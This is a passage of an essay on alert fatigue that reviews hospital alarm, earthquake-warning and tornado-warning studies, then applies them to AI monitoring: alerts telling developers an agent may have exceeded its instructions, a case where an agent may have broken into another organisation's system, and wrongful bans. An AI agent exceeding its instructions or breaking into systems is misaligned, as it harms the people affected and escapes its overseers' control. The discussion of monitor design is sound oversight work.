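Turning off useless alarms has worked well in at least one hospital. In 2014, Whalen and colleagues reported that a heart unit at Boston Medical Center had silenced minor alarms that staff routinely ignored and made the important ones harder to ignore. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 to 10,000 a week, and the hospital reported no resulting harm to patients. The study compared the unit before and after the change without a control group, and serious events were probably too rare for it to rule out a small increase in risk.

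An AI company could start by counting how often each type of alert led someone to act in the last three months. If reviewers dismissed all 300 alerts of one type, up to about 1% of such alerts could still be real. At that rate, the alert would be worth keeping if catching a real event prevents more than 99 times the harm that a false alarm causes. This might justify keeping an alert for stolen model weights, but not one for rude messages.

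Staff may also ignore an alert because it tells them too little or goes to a team that can't act on it. In those cases the company should fix the alert before it considers retiring it. When the company does retire an alert, it should stop notifying people but keep the log, since a weak sign can still matter in combination with others, as the early signs of the Hugging Face breach did.

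## How false alarms and missed events affect public trust

The public gets far fewer alerts than the professionals who handle them, but officials worry that the public, like those professionals, will stop paying attention if many alerts are false. This is the *cry wolf* hypothesis, named after the fable of the boy whose neighbors stopped believing him. If the hypothesis is right, a false alarm wastes a response and may also lead someone to ignore a later, correct alert.

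Surveys about earthquake alerts mostly suggest that people forgive false alarms, but studies of tornado warnings are less reassuring. Part of the difference may come from what researchers measured, since asking people whether they would tolerate a false alarm is much easier than finding out whether they took cover at the next warning.

### What people say about false earthquake alerts

*Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast* (Bostrom, McBride and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of 1,219 adults in California, 1,020 in Oregon and 1,037 in Washington. Majorities in all three states said they would still want alerts if some were false, and only 24% of respondents expected a false alert to annoy them. But most respondents were guessing how they would feel, because Oregon and Washington did not yet have statewide phone alerts and only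 a quarter of the Californians had heard of ShakeAlert.

On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the country's first public earthquake alert. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterward, including some who had received the alert and some outside the alerted area. Most were still motivated to follow the guidance in future alerts, and they were fairly tolerant of false ones. The survey measured reactions to a real false alarm, but only one, and it recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did.

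During the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, an alert meant for part of Los Angeles County went to all of it. The mistake had little effect on trust in Wireless Emergency Alerts, according to *From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster that treats the fires as a model for earthquake aftershocks.

The best-documented reactions to the false Nevada alert of December 2025 came from politicians, so they don't show whether residents will respond to the next alert. Five members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) that the alert had "understandably caused confusion among emergency managers and the public". California's governor blamed federal funding cuts, and the Department of the Interior called this "deeply irresponsible", as Graff reported.

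Google has by far the largest survey because it includes one in its Android earthquake alerts. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. More than 1.5 million people responded, and 85% found the alert "very helpful", according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025). Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* reported that 84% said they would trust the system more next time.

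These figures probably make the system look better than it is. People who liked an alert may be more willing to answer questions about it, and people who never got one were not surveyed. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, for example, a survey of this kind would have left out nearly everyone the system failed.

### What people do when an earthquake alert arrives

People can approve of an alert system and still not protect themselves when it goes off. Nakayachi, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Residents’ Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan*, surveyed 299 people about a public earthquake warning in June 2018 and 450 about another that July. Most had stayed where they were and braced themselves mentally. They considered the warning effective because it gave them time to do this, and they expected to do the same next time.

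Two later surveys asked people what they did first and what they did next after an alert reached their phones. Doshisha University's *Improving the Effectiveness of Earthquake Early Warning Systems* (2024) gives the results:

| | Chiba, October 2021 | Ishikawa, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| First paid attention to the phone | About 34% | 46% |
| Protected themselves immediately | 7% | Less than 10% |
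| Took no protective action, or no action at all | 36% | 30–40% |

In the Chiba survey, 829 people first looked at the screen, and only 51 of them then protected themselves. The researchers recommend holding drills and adding an instruction such as "protect yourself now" to the message.

These surveys can't show whether Japan's many false and precautionary alerts are the reason people rarely take cover after an alert, because they did not compare people who had received more false alarms with people who had received fewer. People also rarely take cover when there is no alert. In the survey by Bostrom and colleagues, only 13% of those whose latest earthquake had been strong or violent said they had dropped, covered and held on, compared with 7% for weaker shaking. Most people apparently lack the habit of taking cover, whatever they think of the warning.

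Google's results are more encouraging. Among people who received Android's most urgent alert, the most common response was to drop, cover and hold on, according to Stogaitis. That alert tells people what to do, which may explain part of the difference from Japan. However, fewer than half may have responded this way, and people who took cover may have been more eager to report it.

### What the tornado studies found

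US forecasters have issued false alarms for decades, so researchers have much more evidence to study. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no confirmed tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Later studies surveyed residents, beginning with *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), which used a large regional survey, and *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 804 people in counties that had recently had a warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the Southeast.

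The "false alarm rate" in the table is the share of warnings that were false.

| Study | What it measured | Link with the actual false alarm rate | Link with the rate people perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | A rise of one standard deviation went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust, and what people said they would do in a hypothetical warning | Experience partly explained how accurate people thought warnings were | People who saw more errors had less trust, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act |
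| Trainor and colleagues | What people did in a recent warning | Where it was higher, fewer people acted | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | What people said they had done after a past warning | None found | People who perceived a higher rate were slightly more likely to have acted |

The evidence from Simmons and Sutter is the most worrying because it concerns casualties rather than opinions. But they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. They controlled for other influences on casualties, such as each tornado's strength, but places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may differ in ways the data don't capture.

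Trainor and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether false alarms change how people respond to warnings. They contacted people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. They estimate that when a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took protective action were about 18% lower. If 80% of people would otherwise act, about 77% would act with the higher false alarm rate. To their knowledge, this is the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, and they urge caution in interpreting it.

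Lim and colleagues could not confirm the effect that Trainor and colleagues found. Lim's estimates have wide margins of error, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that an effect as large as Trainor's is unlikely in that sample. Neither study settles the matter. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed may have remembered older warnings less accurately, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, so they had no accurate warnings from that period for comparison.

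People are bad at estimating how often tornado warnings are false. In one study, residents of the Southeast put the rate at 39% on average, when it was about 87%. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale where 10 meant "very frequent", although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Neither study found a reliable connection between a county's actual rate and what its residents believed.

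The actual false alarm rate may affect people who don't know it because they learn from experience without counting, just as someone can lose faith in a weather app without knowing how often it was wrong. Or the counties with more false alarms may have something else in common that keeps people from sheltering. People who shelter during a false alarm may also remember it better than people who don't, which could explain why those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act.

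### What a cry wolf effect would do to a threshold

Even a modest effect of false alarms on people's response would matter when a company or agency sets a threshold. In the earthquake simulation by Minson and colleagues, lowering the alert threshold from a 10% to a 5% chance of damage caught 15% more damaging earthquakes but raised the share of alerts that were false by nine percentage points. The lower threshold therefore protects more people unless the extra false alarms reduce their response by more than about 13%.

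Suppose half of the recipients take cover at the higher threshold, and earthquake alerts lose credibility at the rate that Trainor and colleagues estimated for tornadoes. The extra false alarms would then reduce the share who take cover from 50% to about 45.5%:

| Threshold | Damaging earthquakes caught | Recipients who take cover | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of damage | 73% | 50% | 36.5% |
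| 5% chance of damage | 84% | 45.5% | 38.2% |

The lower threshold is still better, but the cry wolf effect cancels most of its benefit. If only 10% of people took cover to begin with, which is closer to what the Japanese surveys found, the effect would cancel all of the benefit.

Simmons and Sutter similarly found that, for tornadoes, the harm from false alarms roughly equaled the benefit of longer warnings. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse. US forecasters have since raised their threshold anyway, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his study suggests that raising the threshold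 to do so would not save many lives, and that better forecasts would.

### Why tornadoes and earthquakes might differ

One possible reason is frequency, since one false alarm is much easier to forgive than repeated ones. Lim and colleagues surveyed people in counties that had averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, of which about 11 were false at the average false-alarm rate. The Israelis had received one false earthquake alert. In six years, ShakeAlert had sent only one alert without a real earthquake, although many people got precautionary alerts for shaking they never felt.

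Responding to a tornado warning also takes more effort than responding to an earthquake alert. People warned of a tornado are supposed to shelter at once, possibly for half an hour or more, and those in mobile homes have to go to another building. People who get an earthquake alert only need to spend a minute under a table. They can fall or collide as they rush for cover, but *Truaa Earthquake Early Warning System for Israel* estimated that unnecessary alerts would cause about a tenth as much injury as giving people less time to react.

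But frequency and effort can't be the whole explanation. Before the false earthquake alert, Israelis had received missile alerts almost daily for a year, and these are more disruptive than an earthquake alert. Yet Yagoda-Biran and colleagues found that people tolerated false missile alerts more than false earthquake alerts. People may accept more errors when they are sure the danger is real.

Trainor and colleagues point out that no official or informal system tells the public that a tornado warning was false, let alone why. Residents often can't tell for themselves whether a warning was false, because a tornado that missed their street might have hit the next town. By contrast, after the false Nevada earthquake alert, a ShakeAlert spokesman identified the kind of data that had triggered it the same day, and USGS later published the causes.

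Explaining a false alarm matters because people don't regard all false alarms alike. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, some described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened, and others described an unjustified warning. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. An agency that explains a reasonable mistake may keep people from seeing it as careless, but none of these studies tested whether that makes them more likely to respond next time.

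Earthquake researchers have mostly measured attitudes toward false alerts, and attitudes toward false tornado warnings look fairly good too. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% of people said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. The most common feelings included relief and gratitude that the tornado had not come. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two hazards is real until someone follows the same people through several false earthquake alerts and records what they do.

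### Missed, late and unneeded alerts

People seem to resent a missed event more than a false alarm. In the West Coast survey, 32% expected to be annoyed if they felt shaking without getting an alert, compared with 24% for a false alert, and 26% expected to worry, compared with 18%. Yet more people said they would still want the system if it sometimes missed earthquakes than if it sometimes sent false alerts. These answers are consistent because a system that misses an earthquake fails people when they need it, but leaves them no worse off than having no system, so they have no reason to turn it off.

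The Los Angeles wildfires are a better test because both kinds of error happened in the same disaster. Husker and colleagues found that the mistaken countywide alert did little damage to trust, but that people were unhappiest if they had to evacuate and their alert came late or never came.

Late alerts may do less harm to trust than missing ones. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used an AI model to analyze 511 posts on X after the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. They found that people who got an alert before the shaking rated it more useful, and concluded that "timeliness is accuracy in the user's mind". But when they checked the model's labels, they found that most of the posts labeled as describing an alert after the shaking came from people who never got one. Of the 35 posts that criticized the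 system, four complained that the warning was too short, and the other 31 came from people who had expected an alert and received none. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to post, and only 30 posts could be used to study future trust.

Google's survey also suggests that late alerts can increase trust. According to Scimex, 36% of respondents received their alert before they noticed shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterward. If the same people answered both questions, at least two thirds of those alerted during or after the shaking said they would trust the system more, since 84% of all respondents said so. Still, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that timely alerts in the Istanbul earthquake substantially increased future trust.

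The people closest to an earthquake have the most reason to complain about late alerts. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Northern California in December 2022, those who felt the worst shaking said the alert left too little time to take cover, according to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test*. An operator may not notice such problems in its own records. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) found that people reported more late and missed alerts than ShakeAlert's publication times would suggest, because delivery to phones added long and variable delays.

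Precautionary earthquake alerts bother people surprisingly little. Among Android users who received an alert but felt nothing, 79% called it very helpful. In a survey on the West Coast, 62% of respondents thought alerts would be useful for weak or mild shaking, and another 5% wanted them even when nobody would feel anything.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Americans' interest in alerts for weak shaking could decline as they gain experience. They discuss earlier surveys by Becker, Nakayachi and their colleagues, in which people in New Zealand and Japan preferred alerts only for stronger shaking. Both countries have had damaging earthquakes in recent years. New Zealand has no national warning system, so fatigue with one can't explain the preference there. Living through strong earthquakes may be enough to make people less interested in alerts for weak ones.

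### What to tell people after an error

After a false alert, more than 40% of West Coast respondents wanted to know immediately what had happened, and slightly more wanted this after a missed alert. Researchers and practitioners therefore advise agencies to prepare messages for both cases. The Alerting Authority, a podcast about emergency alerts, uses the Hawaii missile alert to argue that such messages preserve trust, reduce fear and prevent confusion.

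An agency should cancel a false alert without waiting to explain the error, because people may still be acting on the alert. USGS did not publish the five faulty readings behind the Nevada alert until January 13, 2026, 40 days later. That delay is reasonable for a technical investigation, provided that the agency says in the meantime what it knows and what it is still checking.

The message also has to come from someone people recognize. Only 43% of Californians who had heard of ShakeAlert knew that USGS ran it. A correction may look like another mistake if it comes from an agency that most recipients don't connect with the alert. During the wildfires, people trusted Watch Duty most, an app whose map updates as a fire spreads, perhaps because they could check for themselves what was happening.

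People need accurate expectations of an alert system before it fails. Nearly half of West Coast respondents said they would need more than 30 seconds of warning, which few people near a damaging earthquake will get. People who wrongly believed that ShakeAlert always gives a warning before shaking starts rated it as more useful. An agency could keep these people satisfied by not correcting the mistake, but only until they first receive a late alert.

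Stating how likely an alert is to be right may also help. In a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing temperatures did, and it also improved their decisions. This experiment is stronger evidence than a survey of what people want to be told, but a road manager has more time to consider a probability than someone with eight seconds to take cover.

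### Who bears the cost of a wrong AI alert

None of these studies asked people about AI monitors, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They are most relevant to people who have to act on an alert, such as a developer whom OpenAI warns that an agent may have exceeded its instructions.

For that developer, an alert is more like a tornado warning than an earthquake alert. Checking the agent's work could take an hour, the alerts may come repeatedly, and OpenAI explains little about each one. A company in OpenAI's position should therefore expect some developers to stop checking, even if they say in a survey that they value the service.

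An AI company can test whether explaining false alarms affects how developers respond to later alerts. This is easier for the company than for a weather service because it knows who received each alert and can often see what happened to the AI agent next. For example, it could randomly choose half of the developers who get a false alarm, send them a short explanation of the cause, and compare how many in each group respond to their next alert within an hour. It would need about 1,100 developers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80%. A smaller company might have to run the test for months or look only for larger effects.

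A single mistaken warning to another organization probably does little lasting harm if the sender corrects it quickly. The Israeli and Los Angeles cases both suggest this, and a security team that checks its logs unnecessarily loses only an hour or two. In the Medicare case, the prime minister complained that OpenAI had waited too long to tell anyone. A company that is unsure whether its agent broke into someone's system therefore risks more by staying silent than by sending a clearly labeled warning that turns out to be wrong.

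The earthquake surveys apply much less well to users whom a monitor accuses, because a false alarm harms them, while the monitor is meant to protect other people. Accused users also don't receive alerts that they could start to ignore. They are more likely to leave, or to stop discussing anything that might look suspicious, as patients may have done when therapists had to warn others about them.

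A general satisfaction survey would include few, if any, wrongly banned users. If a company wrongly bans one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including none of them. If the company surveys people inside its app, it will miss everyone who is still banned, just as Google's survey missed people who got no alert. The company should instead contact users whose bans it has reversed, ask how the mistake affected them, and compare the share still using the service three months later with the share among similar users it never flagged.

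The advice about messages applies more directly. After a wrongful suspension, the company can restore access, then tell the user what went wrong, such as confusing two people's accounts, and confirm that it has removed the flag from their record. It should also tell all users in advance that the monitor will raise false alarms and miss some events, and publish how many bans it reverses. If it has reported someone to the police, it should send them the correction too, because restoring the account won't stop an investigation.

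In the earthquake alert surveys, people were more annoyed by missed events than by false alarms, but this doesn't show that a company should report more users to the police. Respondents were comparing a false alert on their own phone with an earthquake they felt but got no alert for. They were not asked how many other people the police should visit by mistake to prevent one attack.
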